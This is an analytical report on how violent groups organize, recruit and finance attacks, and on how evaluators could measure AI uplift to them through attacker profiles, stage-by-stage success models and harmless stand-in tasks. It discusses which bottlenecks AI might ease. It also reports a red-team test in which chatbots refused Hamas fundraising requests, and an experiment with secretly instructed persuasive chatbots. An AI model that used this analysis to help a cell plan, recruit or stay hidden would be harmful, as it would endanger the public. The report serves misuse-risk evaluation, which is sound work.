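Despite these risks, larger groups generally kill more people. *The Nature of the Beast* (Asal and Rethemeyer, 2008) compared terrorist organizations and found that size, ideology, control of territory and connections to other groups helped predict how many people they killed. State sponsorship, the organization's age and its home country's characteristics did not. Their companion study, *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak* (2008), found that only 39% of 395 groups killed anyone between 1998 and 2005, and that larger groups and those with more allies were more likely to have done so.

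Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, found that larger groups attacked more often but did not kill significantly more people per attack. Across the 910 organizations they followed over time, the typical delay between attacks was roughly inversely proportional to the number already carried out, so the wait after the tenth attack was about a tenth as long as the wait after the first.

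Clauset and Gleditsch compare a growing group to a factory that adds production lines. Each cell takes just as long to prepare an attack, but more cells work at the same time. They argue that a group's supply of labor limits how often it can attack, because people have to plan and carry out each attack and the work cannot be automated. They expected better technology to help only modestly, although they thought computers might loosen this limit for cyberattacks.

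If they are right, software that saves labor would lead to more attacks but not necessarily deadlier ones. That would be a reason to worry less about organizational help with mass-casualty weapons. But their data cannot show whether this holds for small groups. Experts estimated each organization's size by placing it in a broad band, the smallest being 1 to 100 people, so the data do not distinguish a cell of four from a cell of twelve. The attacks were also overwhelmingly conventional, whereas a complicated weapon might require a minimum number of specialists.

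Some evidence suggests that a group's structure affects whether it can carry out the most ambitious violence. *Organizing for Resistance* (Wong, Jung and Heger, 2012) argues that a group needs central leadership and specialized roles to sustain large-scale violence, though these do not guarantee it. *Success, Lethality, and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda* (Helfstein and Wright, 2011) compares al-Qaeda's core with the looser movement it inspired. The movement used smaller cells and succeeded more often, but the core caused more casualties. This is consistent with larger organizations accepting a higher risk of failure to attempt harder attacks, although the core may also have had more capable members.

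Groups can also get help without taking on members. In *Friends, Enemies, and Rivals*, Asal, Phillips and Rethemeyer studied 580 organizations between 1998 and 2007 and found that those with more allies tended to be more lethal. They think this is because allies share weapons, intelligence and expertise. Rivalries seemed to matter even more, perhaps because competing groups use violence to stand out. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since deadly groups may also attract more allies. If outside expertise does make groups deadlier, an AI model that supplies some of it might have a similar effect without requiring them to trust another organization.

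### How groups learn while hiding

A group with enough people still needs to turn what its members know into something the group can use. RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005) breaks this process into acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge. If only one member knows how to do something, the group loses that ability if the member is arrested. Teaching others protects against this, but it requires more communication and leaves more people who could reveal what they know.

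According to RAND, members can easily send each other written instructions but often have to meet in person to pass on tacit knowledge. Secrecy therefore especially hinders groups attempting unfamiliar technical work. The Provisional Irish Republican Army tried to protect itself by dividing its members into separate cells, but the cells stayed in contact because members still had to share some kinds of knowledge.

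Patrizio Peci, a leader of Italy's Red Brigades, described a similar problem. When the group was small, members discussed in detail the mistakes that had led to arrests. As it grew and split into compartments, it gained experience but became worse at learning from it, because such discussions were almost impossible. Everyone ended up doing more or less what they wanted.

Stable membership helps. One PIRA unit in South Armagh worked together for many years, and it made fewer mistakes and had fewer arrests than the group's other units. RAND attributes this to the unit's long experience, though the low number of arrests may also partly explain the experience, since a unit that avoids arrest keeps its members for longer.

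RAND studied five groups chosen for their reputation for innovation. Because the study did not compare them with groups that learned poorly, it cannot show how much learning contributed to the five groups' success. It does explain why adding an expert may help a group less than its leaders hope. The expert can help only if other members understand the advice, put it into practice and report honestly on the results.

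### Aum Shinrikyo had money and people

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a useful test of these ideas because it had resources that most violent groups lack. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, a lot of money, its own buildings and members with scientific training. It tried to develop biological and chemical weapons, and *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) also describes nuclear ambitions.

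Secrecy constrained Aum Shinrikyo less than one might expect. RAND counts the cult among the groups that had a safe place to experiment. People living near its facilities complained to environmental agencies about strange smells, but the authorities did not realize what the smells meant. The cult had years to work on its weapons before the police moved against it.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological program failed. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls it the most extensive such program by any non-state group yet discovered, but its attacks are not known to have killed anyone. The chemical program got further. On March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult had wanted to kill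 far more, but it prepared the attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) attributes much of the difference between the cult's chemical and biological programs to the kind of skill each required. The study drew on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Danzig said when presenting it that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while trained chemists can follow a familiar recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's leading biologist, Seiichi Endo, had studied viruses, but the biological program relied mostly on bacteria. RAND similarly argues that Aum's members could not make good use of the information they gathered because biological weapons were too different from anything the group had done before.

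Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programs, places more weight on management. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she argues that tacit knowledge often belongs to a team and depends on how its members work together. They need time, stable jobs and the freedom to discuss problems, and secrecy makes all three harder to provide. On this view, hiring a better biologist might not have saved the program if the biologist had to work alone or was afraid to admit failure.

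Danzig and colleagues also provide some support for this, finding that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and pay for weapons programs but distorted how members developed and assessed them. Yet poor management cannot easily explain why the chemical program did so much better than the biological one, since both had the same leader and source of money. The chemical team may have had better people or an easier task, but nobody can separate these explanations with only two programs to compare.

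Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not deter the cult. This makes the case less reassuring than the death toll suggests. A group that can keep trying after failures has more chances to find a method that works, and Aum's money and loyal members probably allowed it to keep trying. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* also stresses how few cases of attempted bioterrorism there are to learn from. Aum's failure therefore does not show that the next program would fail too.

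Aum's case proves that money, a large membership and formal scientific training are not enough. They still matter, since a poorer group could hardly have built Aum's chemical program. The evidence about management is weaker, because nobody can observe how a better-run Aum would have done.

This evidence makes it harder to decide what AI evaluations should measure. Aum had much of the organizational capacity that most plots lack, but it still ran into technical problems. Help with recruitment or fundraising would have done little for its biologists, while a good technical adviser might have helped them a great deal. But if Ouagrham-Gormley is right, help with coordinating the work and spotting errors could also have helped. An evaluation that combined all organizational help into one score would hide the difference between that kind of help and help with recruitment or fundraising.

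### Whether software could replace members

If AI could do some members' work, a complicated plot would need fewer recruits, and its leaders would have fewer people to supervise. This is the main reason to think AI's organizational help might matter even if AI teaches a group nothing new about weapons.

Suppose the group of twelve in the earlier example, which has a 54% chance of staying secret, would succeed 40% of the time if it did. Its overall chance of success is then about 22%. If software could replace eight members without any loss of quality or any new risk, the remaining four would have an overall chance of about 33%. The group would be about one and a half times as likely to succeed with the same plan and weapon.

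Those conditions are hard to meet, because using software can leave new evidence, such as account details and stored conversations, and the company running it may notice and report suspicious use. In this example, replacing the eight members would make the plot more secret only if the software added less than about a 34% chance of exposure. That leaves considerable room, but the limit drops quickly if the software replaces fewer people, to 5% if it replaces only one.

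Software may also be a poor substitute for the members a group needs most. It cannot carry supplies, and written advice may not replace years of practice in a laboratory. A model that gives wrong advice that sounds confident could lead four people to attempt something that only twelve could do properly. Some groups might use AI to manage more members instead of replacing them, which would increase the group's capacity without making it easier to hide.

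The hypothesis is therefore that a group with AI can complete the same complex task, to the same standard, with fewer people, and that the software adds less risk of exposure than the members it replaces would have. This is narrower than the claim that AI helps terrorists to organize. If groups with AI still need just as many people, or if the records they leave behind are as likely to expose them as an extra recruit, then AI has not eased the trade-off between size and secrecy.

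## Defining the group, the comparison and the quantity to measure

Whether AI lets four people do the work of twelve depends on who the four are, what help they already have and how well they must do the work. An evaluator has to define all three before running a test, because different choices can make the same model look harmless or alarming.

### Describing the group

James Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Technical sophistication is skill with AI models, from typing questions into a chatbot to retraining a model. Prior domain knowledge is what the attacker already knows about the relevant field, such as chemistry. Operational infrastructure is the equipment and facilities the attacker already has, and financial capacity is what the attacker could still buy. Time horizon is how long the attacker pursues the goal, including preparation.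 Organizational capacity, which has five tiers, is how the people involved work together.

| Tier | People | How they work together |
|---|---|---|
| Siloed | 1, or a cluster of 2 to 4 | Everyone does everything |
| Group | about 4 to 12 | Informal leadership, no fixed roles |
| Specialized | 12 to 30 | Defined roles, with a few people coordinating |
| Structured | 30 to 100 | Central command and a formal hierarchy |
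| Institutional | 100 or more | Knowledge that survives the loss of any member |

A cell of four falls on the border between the two lowest tiers. These tiers differ in leadership, so the evaluator should ask whether one of the four usually makes the decisions.

The tiers are coarse for groups this small, putting one person and three people in the same tier even though only the three can betray one another. The six attributes also don't cover how well a group hides. Four old friends who tell nobody about their plans could get the same profile as four strangers who met last month on a public forum. An evaluator who wants to measure organizational help should add trust and operational security to the profile.

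The next table fills in a profile for an invented cell of four friends with $15,000 and four months. The last column follows Zhang's advice on how each attribute should affect a test's design.

| Attribute | Tier | The cell | Consequence for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic | Uses ordinary chatbots | Testers type plain questions and do not modify the model |
| Prior domain knowledge | Aware | Knows the main concepts and can follow instructions | Testers get hints for steps the cell could manage alone |
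| Organizational capacity | Group | Four friends, one of whom usually leads | Teams of four share the work over several sessions |
| Operational infrastructure | General | Home computers and public websites | No special equipment or restricted data |
| Financial capacity | Low ($1,000 to $50,000) | $15,000 | A spending limit that includes the cost of AI |
| Time horizon | Sustained (one to six months) | Four months | Time to get used to the tools before scoring starts |

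The budget and the schedule are realistic. Zhang cites a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which would fall in the low tier or below. For 272 American cases with usable dates, his quartiles give a median planning time of about 95 days.

A full profile also shows what kind of help an attacker lacks. One of Zhang's examples is a graduate microbiologist who works alone, has little money and can use a shared university laboratory. A model can teach this person little about microbiology but might help a lot with logistics and planning. Zhang suggests testing this case with planning tasks and trained scientists rather than factual questions or undergraduates. An evaluator whose policy described the attacker only as "moderately capable" would have no reason to choose these tests.

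### Choosing the baseline

The profile helps set the baseline, because it records what the cell could do without the model, but evaluators still have to decide which other tools to allow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's safety policy compares a model with the tools available in 2021. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI. Fixed baselines like these make results comparable from year to year, but they leave out last year's models, which a cell planning an attack today can download.

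Suppose teams complete a planning exercise 20% of the time with a search engine, 30% with an older free model and 36% with a new one. The success rate with the new model is 1.8 times the rate with the search engine and 1.2 times the rate with the older model. The larger ratio estimates how much AI has added in total, and the smaller one estimates how much releasing the new model would add. Zhang warns that if one developer reports the first ratio and another reports the second, each is measuring "a delta against a different zero".

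A search engine alone is too weak a baseline for organizational work. The cell also has spreadsheets, messaging apps, translation software and perhaps a relative who can do bookkeeping. If volunteers without AI are not allowed to ask anyone for help, the test will overestimate what AI contributes.

A cousin who advises the group could also expose it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that AI combines the adaptability of human guidance with the secrecy of working alone. A team with AI and a team without it might produce equally good plans, but the team without AI might have needed to consult three outsiders. Evaluators should therefore count outside contacts as well as score the plans.

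CSIS adds gates to its image of a ladder. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, which has nothing to do with how bad the outcome would be. CSIS recommends that an evaluation cover six things, which might look like this for the invented cell:

- the harmful outcome and its threshold, such as an attack that injures at least four people;
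- the actor and the resources the actor already has, as in the profile above;
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens, such as the cell's inability to keep its preparations on schedule;
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, such as finishing in three months instead of four;
- the human work and physical constraints that remain, such as having to collect supplies in person;
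- any help that the same capability gives defenders, such as sorting tips from the public faster.

The fourth item is especially useful for measuring organizational help. Most uplift trials score accuracy or completion, so they would miss help that let a group prepare faster or with fewer outside contacts but didn't change the quality of its plan.

### Three quantities an evaluator could measure

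The easiest quantity to measure is performance on one function. Volunteers might draw up a budget or a delivery schedule with and without AI, and judges would score the results. But the function tested may not be what holds attackers back.

Phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, illustrate the problem. Language models write them well, but *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found no surge in attacks after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a provider of free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, though they say criminals may have been slow to adopt AI.

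Cormac Herley argues that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test that rewards convincing emails would measure the wrong skill. The phishing figures are too old to describe the effect of today's models, but an evaluator can test for the wrong skill in any organizational task.

A second option is to count the people AI replaces. CSIS ends its article by suggesting that evaluators ask how many hands AI "removes from the workflow". An evaluator could measure this by giving the same exercise to teams of different sizes, with and without AI, and finding the smallest team that meets a fixed standard. If teams need five people to finish in at least half of their attempts without AI, and only three with it, AI has replaced two people.

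The number of people AI replaces is a suitable measure for violent groups because each member could expose the group. But that number depends on the standard of work required, since AI might replace two people on a rough plan and nobody on a careful one. AI can also save working hours without replacing anyone. If a model does a quarter of each member's work in a cell of four, it saves as many hours as one member works, but the cell still needs all four people if each has a skill that the others lack.

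New recruits are riskier for a group than old friends, so the evaluator should also record which roles AI fills and whether the group would otherwise have had to recruit outsiders to fill them.

The third quantity, the change in a plot's chance of success, is closest to what governments want to know. Nobody can measure it directly, because no ethical experiment lets a plot run to completion. Evaluators can only estimate it by combining results on separate functions with assumptions about everything else. The first two quantities are most useful as inputs to this estimate, but are also worth reporting separately so that readers can replace assumptions they reject.

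### Tasks that are both technical and organizational

Some tasks need both technical and organizational capacity. To acquire materials, a group needs the technical knowledge to identify what it needs and the organizational ability to find a supplier, pay and take delivery without attracting attention. A single score for acquisition would not show which of the two the model had improved.

Evaluators could record why each attempt failed, to separate technical mistakes from organizational ones. Ordering the wrong item is a technical mistake, while choosing the right item but missing the delivery is an organizational one. For biological work, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure, as well as separate results for each type of user.

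Even with careful records, the two kinds of help can overlap. If better technical advice shortens the list of things a group must buy, the group also deals with fewer suppliers and has fewer chances to arouse suspicion. The evaluator can count this gain as technical knowledge uplift, because it started there, or as organizational capacity uplift, because it had its effect there. Either choice is reasonable, but using both would count the gain twice.

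### Dividing a plot into stages

To estimate a plot's chance of success, researchers divide it into stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one. Murray and colleagues do this for cyberattacks, and Anterola and colleagues do it for cyber and biological attacks. With five stages, the formula is:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

*P* is the chance that the plot succeeds, and each *p* is the chance of getting through one stage, given that the group gets through the stages before it in the formula. The stages can overlap in time. For example, a group has to hold together and stay undetected throughout the plot, but it may acquire materials in a week.

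Expected harm also depends on how many groups try and how much damage a successful attack does:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × *P* × harm per success

The biological model by Anterola and colleagues has six stages, none of which concerns holding a group together. The last stage covers evading official controls, such as the screening of DNA orders, but not evading the informants and worried relatives who expose many plots. An evaluator who used the model unchanged would leave out much of a group's capacity to organize.

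The table below includes these obstacles. All its numbers are invented, and it compares one large technical gain with several smaller organizational ones.

| Stage | Without AI | Technical help | Organizational help | Organizational help that also exposes the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the group together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Staying undetected | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Acquiring materials | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
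| Technical work | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Carrying out the attack | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Chance of success** | **0.0072** | **0.0144** | **0.0194** | **0.0086** |
| **Compared with no AI** | **1** | **2** | **2.7** | **1.2** |

Without AI, the plot succeeds about 7 times in 1,000. Technical help that doubles the chance of completing the technical work also doubles the plot's chance of success. Each organizational gain is smaller, but together they multiply the chance of success by 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.7.

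The last column shows that if using AI leaves traces that lower the group's chance of staying undetected to 0.2, most of the benefit disappears. Below about 0.17, the group would be worse off than without AI, even though it would be better at holding together and acquiring materials. A test that scored only those two stages would show an improvement in both cases. Estimating how often AI use exposes plotters requires evidence from actual cases.

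Small gains can also stay below a threshold that applies to one stage at a time. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic set a twofold threshold for a trial of written biological protocols, and that Claude Opus 4.5 came just short of it at 1.97. Protocol scores are not probabilities, so they cannot be put directly into the formula. But if a developer set a twofold limit for every stage, a model that raised the chance of success at two stages by half would stay within the limit at each stage and still multiply the plot's chance of success by 2.25.

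### Why a weak stage has no extra leverage

In this model, multiplying the value for any stage by a given factor multiplies the result by the same factor. Doubling the technical stage from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the result, and so would doubling the acquisition stage from 0.4 to 0.8. Help with the weakest stage therefore doesn't necessarily matter most, although people often assume it does.

A weak stage has more room for improvement. The technical stage, at 0.2, could rise fivefold before reaching certainty, while the execution stage, at 0.6, could rise only by a factor of about 1.7. An equal gain in percentage points also matters more at a weak stage, because it is a larger proportional increase. Adding ten points multiplies the chance of success by 1.5 at the technical stage, but by less than 1.2 at the execution stage.

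Improving the three organizational stages together could raise the chance of success even more than improving the technical one. Their combined chance is only 0.06, so perfecting all three would multiply the chance of success by almost 17. This result depends on the invented numbers and on how many stages the evaluator counts as organizational.

Murray and colleagues use the same logic to divide the credit for an increase in risk among the factors. They take the logarithm of each factor's gain, which turns multiplication into addition, and calculate each factor's share of the total. In the example with organizational help alone, concealment and acquisition would each get about 41% of the credit, and holding the group together would get about 18%.

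Anterola and colleagues argue that even very large gains at the informational stages of a biological attack may not substantially raise the chance of success while the physical stages remain hard. This is right about the absolute chance, since doubling one in 100,000 still gives a small number, but the ratio still doubles. Better information stops increasing the ratio only when success at the informational stages is already nearly certain, as it may be at some of them for a capable model. They also warn that laboratory automation is making the physical stages easier, so any reassurance from their difficulty may be temporary.

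### When the stages depend on one another

The multiplication is exact only if each probability is the chance of success at that stage for groups that succeeded at the earlier ones. Evaluators who test each stage on separate groups of volunteers and multiply the averages can get the wrong answer, because a competent group tends to do well at several stages.

Suppose half of all cells are competent and pass each of two stages 70% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 40% at each stage, and multiplying the two averages gives 16%. But 25% of cells pass both stages, because most of the cells that reach the second stage are competent.

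Correlation can also make uplift look larger than it is. If AI raises the weak cells' chance of passing the second stage from 10% to 40%, the average for all cells at that stage rises from 40% to 55%, and a test of that stage alone would show a gain of more than a third. But the share of cells that pass both stages rises only from 25% to 26.5%, because most weak cells still fail the first. Anterola and colleagues recommend estimating the biological stages separately for each type of actor. This helps, but they admit that experts disagree about how well such estimates capture the connections between stages.

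The stages are also connected by time, because faster preparation leaves less time for a cell to be discovered. If the daily risk of discovery is constant and a cell has a 30% chance of staying hidden through four months of preparation, it has about a 55% chance of staying hidden through two. A model that halved the preparation time would almost double the cell's chance of staying undetected, even if it gave no advice about secrecy. An evaluator who counted faster work only under the technical stage would miss this effect on secrecy.

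A group may have several ways to acquire the same thing. If each of two independent routes works 25% of the time, a group that can try both succeeds about 44% of the time. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a stage as a single route understates the danger. Murray and colleagues distinguish attackers who can try every route from those who can try only one. A violent cell may be closer to the second kind, because every approach to a stranger could expose it. If so, AI that suggested more routes would help it less than the two-route calculation suggests.

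A lone actor skips some stages. There is no group to hold together, for example, so the probability of success at that stage is 1. Suppose the lone actor's other chances are 0.5 for staying undetected, 0.3 for acquisition, 0.05 for technical work and 0.5 for execution. The overall probability is then 0.00375, about half the figure for the four-person cell without AI. If AI doubled only the lone actor's chance at the technical stage, the overall probability would rise to 0.0075, slightly above that cell's. An evaluator who tested only teams of four would miss that technical advice could in effect replace three people.

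### Counting how many groups try

AI could also increase the number of attacks that people attempt. Murray and colleagues call this volume uplift and define it as a ratio:

volume uplift = (actors with AI × attempts per actor with AI) ÷ (actors at baseline × attempts per actor at baseline)

Suppose 20 groups each attempt an attack every two years on average, which makes 10 attempts a year. If AI raises this to 24 groups that each make three attempts every four years, there are 18 attempts a year and the volume uplift is 1.8. Murray and colleagues define efficacy uplift as the probability that an attempt succeeds with AI divided by the probability without it. If efficacy uplift were 2.7, as in the example of organizational help, successful attacks would become almost five times as common.

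To use both ratios, an evaluator has to decide when an attempt begins. If it begins when four people agree to plan an attack, a group that quarrels and splits up has failed at a stage of its attempt. If it begins when they first try to buy something, the same group never made an attempt, and AI that kept it together would increase the number of attempts rather than the chance of passing a stage. Counting the improvement in both ratios would exaggerate it. Murray and colleagues handle a similar problem by treating some early steps of a cyberattack as certain to succeed and counting complete failures at those steps as a reduction in the number of attempts.

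Their estimates of volume uplift depend heavily on judgment. They built nine scenarios and used historical data and expert review to set the baselines. No data linked AI ability to the number of attackers, so they asked cybersecurity experts what would change if AI could solve test problems of increasing difficulty. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These experts covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The researchers asked each expert for 50 sets of estimates for that scenario alone, and for revised figures after a group discussion.

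For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the real ones on the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities. One gave a figure for the effect of AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

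Volume uplift consists entirely of such quantities, so it is among the least certain parts of the model. The estimated uplift was largest for amateur phishing and data theft with bought passwords. The estimates also implied that the AI of the time would reduce the number of espionage attacks by states. Murray and colleagues suspect that this last result partly reflects how the simulated experts handled uncertainty, and they advise against using any of the exact numbers to make decisions.

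There are few alternatives so far. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, uses expert judgment where data are lacking, as engineers in other dangerous industries do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, outlines only two approaches to modeling AI risk, including this one.

Volume uplift is harder to measure for terrorism with unconventional weapons than for cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues put the number of sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero, so nobody can check experts' estimates against experience. Dividing by a number close to zero also makes the ratio unstable. Suppose two experts both expect one attempt per decade with AI. The volume uplift is 10 if the first thinks the baseline is one per century, and 100 if the second thinks it is one per millennium. Evaluators should therefore publish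 the expected number of attempts, with a range, next to the ratio.

Kempkey and colleagues are more cautious and estimate only the direction of each change. They think AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of terrorist attempts and their success rate, and they are moderately confident because some plotters have already used AI. They are least confident in their judgment about AI that helps separate groups coordinate, because they know of no case in which AI made such cooperation possible.

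## Choosing tests for recruitment, financing, logistics and operational security

An evaluator who has defined the group, the baseline and the quantity to measure still needs a task for the volunteers. Nobody can ask them to recruit for a terrorist cell, so the task has to be harmless, such as recruiting for a charity or planning a surprise party. A good stand-in task is hard for the same reason the real one is. If violent groups struggle mainly to find people they can trust, a contest to write the most appealing leaflet is a poor test of recruitment.

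### Recruitment

Recruitment has more evidence behind it than the other functions because researchers have measured how persuasive chatbots are in several very large experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

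Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average, which is a reason to worry less about personalized propaganda. But the researchers also trained a small, freely downloadable model to be about one and a half times as persuasive as before, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group that wanted a persuasive chatbot would not need the newest commercial model.

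In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Much of the advantage came from the amount of information AI could produce. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

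A recruiter needs people to act, and changing their opinions may not achieve that. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults and real petitions. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The AI versions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and behavior mainly among existing supporters.

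This second result is more worrying for recruitment, because violent groups presumably look for members among their sympathizers. But the effect was small when the task took more effort. The researchers asked participants to click a screen up to 100 times to raise money, which is far less than joining a violent group demands, and AI added an average of 2.3 clicks. That gain was no longer statistically significant when they left out one of the eight petitions.

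Low-stakes choices can also depend heavily on how an experiment presents them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which had 2,012 participants, people chose a sponsored book between 22% and 61% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. Random choice would have given 20%. An evaluator who tested only one way of using AI could easily miss most of its effect, or mistake an unusually strong effect for a typical one.

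All these experiments guaranteed that a conversation would take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and secretly instructed some copies to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

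The secret instruction had so little effect partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mention the subject. Those who did were not much more persuaded. Users also found the chatbot more biased and became less willing to keep using it.

A violent group's recruiter would face a somewhat different situation, since sympathizers may seek out an extremist chatbot to talk about the cause. For them, the open conversation may be the better guide. But the group would still have to attract them to the chatbot, and the experiment suggests that attracting people matters at least as much as what the chatbot says.

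Even a willing recruit may be unreliable or an informant, and researchers know of plots that ended because the plotters approached the wrong person. They have no good count of plots that ended because nobody would join, since most such plans probably leave no record.

Suppose 1% of the people a recruiter approaches would join and 2% would tell the police. Finding one member would take 100 approaches on average, and the chance that none of those 100 people tells the police is about 13%. If AI doubled the share who join, 50 approaches would be enough, and the chance that nobody tells the police would rise to 36%. If AI instead allowed the recruiter to approach 1,000 people with the same message, more would join, but somebody would almost certainly tell the police. An evaluator should therefore measure recruits per person approached as well as total recruits.

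Software might also take over some of the social side of recruitment. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) suggests that a chatbot could act as a mentor or confidant and keep a lonely person engaged for a long time. It notes, however, that most propaganda fails and that recruiters have often relied on face-to-face meetings to secure a commitment. A chatbot can keep someone interested without giving a group's other members any reason to trust that person.

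A suitable stand-in for recruitment into a violent group would be recruitment for something tiring and unpaid, such as clearing litter early every Saturday for eight weeks. Some teams would recruit with AI and others without it, and the main outcome would be the number of recruits per 100 people approached who still turn up in the last week. To test reliability, the organizers could tell each recruit a harmless secret, such as the prize in a raffle, and later have a stranger offer a small reward for it. This test would measure commitment better than a petition does. But volunteers risk nothing by revealing the secret, while members of a violent group may face prison or revenge, so the test could make recruits look either more or less reliable than real ones.

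### Whether money limits small cells

For many small cells, money does not seem to be the main obstacle. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) uses court documents and press reports to study 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. About three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, and only three are estimated to have cost more than $20,000. The most common source of money was members' own wages, welfare payments and savings, which 58% of the cells relied on at least partly. Nearly half the cells paid for everything themselves.

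Crime was another common source of money, used by 38% of the cells in Oftedal's study. ICCT (2017), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, estimated that petty crime provided some of the funding for up to 40% of European plots. Only about a quarter of Oftedal's cells had support from an international terrorist network, and for some of those she inferred the funding from other signs of backing.

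Self-financed cells also carried out their plots more often, in 10 of 19 cases (53%) compared with 4 of 19 (21%) for cells with outside support. This does not show that money made cells less effective, because the self-financed cells tended to be smaller and to choose cheaper, simpler attacks, and they had no financial links to known terrorists that might have drawn attention. The samples are also so small that a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time if the source of funding made no difference.

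Other evidence suggests that a lack of money sometimes limits a group. In almost a third of the cases, the cell or one of its members was short of money. Oftedal counted only what cells had spent before the authorities stopped them, so the foiled plots look cheaper than they would have been. More ambitious plans also cost more. The leader of one cell estimated in 2004 that a plot with a radiological weapon would cost $128,000. Documents from a Jemaah Islamiyah hideout in the Philippines showed that the group had given up several plans, including a chemical factory, because it lacked funds.

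A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop four people planning a simple attack, but it may stop a group that wants an unusual weapon. Money also matters to groups that intend to last, because they have to support members and maintain a network. Oftedal cites some estimates that attacks account for only about a tenth of a terrorist organization's spending.

AI might help such groups write appeals, invent charities or run scams. CSIS expects the main benefit to be fraud, though it adds that terrorist groups are usually less skilled at fraud than specialized criminals. In *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a briefing published by the British defense think tank RUSI, Blazakis calls AI a potential "force multiplier" for fundraising but acknowledges that there are few confirmed cases.

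In a small test included in the briefing, Blazakis asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for fundraising material for Hamas and for help with a novel about laundering drug money. All three refused both requests. He calls the test rudimentary, because a real fundraiser would probably pose as a humanitarian organization. The test also measures refusals, not uplift. If a model agreed to write an appeal, an evaluator would still need to find out whether the appeal raised more money than one written without AI.

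Hackenburg and colleagues measured this for a legitimate charity in the last of their experiments with professional persuaders. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and AI by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

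AI was three times as effective, but the sums are small. At 21 pence per conversation, raising £7,500 would take about 35,000 conversations. Real donors can give more than a pound, so this is not a forecast. But it suggests that the number of people a fundraiser can reach matters more than the quality of the appeal. A violent group would also have to reach those people without attracting attention.

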